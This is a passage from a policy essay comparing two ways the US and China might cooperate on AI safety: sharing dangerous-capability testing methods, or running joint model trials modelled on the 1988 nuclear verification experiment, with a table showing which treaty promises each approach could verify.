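A joint trial could also help each side interpret the other's later tests. In 1988 the on-site measurements gave American scientists a way to improve their seismic estimates of past and future Soviet explosions. Similarly, the US and China could run their own private benchmarks on the two models from the yeast trial and exchange the scores. If a score of 60% on the American benchmark corresponded to 45% on the Chinese one, each government could roughly interpret the other's reports on newer models. They would have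 to repeat the comparison from time to time, because two models are too few for a reliable conversion.

### Sharing methods without accepting results

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the two governments should begin with something much less demanding, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would share ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Neither would have to accept the other's results. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and opposes trades such as looser American controls on chip exports in return for Chinese safety measures.

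Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't expect American officials to believe a Chinese counterpart who says that China is testing for some danger. But he thinks a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. This would build confidence in the other side's understanding but not in its intentions, and an official who understands a test well is also better equipped to fake one.

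Sheehan acknowledges that working out how to test for a capability can be close to working out how to build it. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety and capability precisely enough to apply that ratio, so experts would have to judge each technique separately. If they considered the details too risky to share, he would have them discuss broader approaches to testing.

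MacCarthy and Schonander support the parallel approach and want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. They say the 2024 Geneva talks drifted into politics because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society instead describes both delegations as generalists who lacked the necessary technical capacity. Under either account, at least one delegation lacked people who could compare testing methods in detail.

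The talks planned for November were closer to Sheehan's proposal than to a joint trial, because the US expected to exchange testing methods. But EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not mention checks before release.

The two approaches could support different promises:

| Promise in an agreement | Sharing methods | Joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments will test for biological and cyber dangers | Could support it, because each can explain what it does | Could support it, but would be more than it needs |
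| Both will describe test results in the same terms | Could support it if they agree on definitions and settings | Could also show whether the same score means the same thing in both countries |
| Neither will allow the release of a model above an agreed threshold without safeguards | Could not show whether the other side had complied | Could check declared models, if the results came quickly enough |
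| Neither will secretly develop a model above a threshold | Could not detect a violation | Could not detect one either, without a way to find undeclared models |

States can make some promises without a joint test. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither country's policy depended on the other's. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

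The parallel approach is the better place to start because it is cheaper, exposes less and doesn't require the two governments to agree on a threshold first. A joint trial could follow, and it would bring some of the same benefits. According to Lab-to-Lab, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result of the 1988 experiment was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, not the monitoring procedures. But if one government gives something up in return for a promise about the other's models, it needs a way to check that promise, and shared methods alone can't provide one. Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient.
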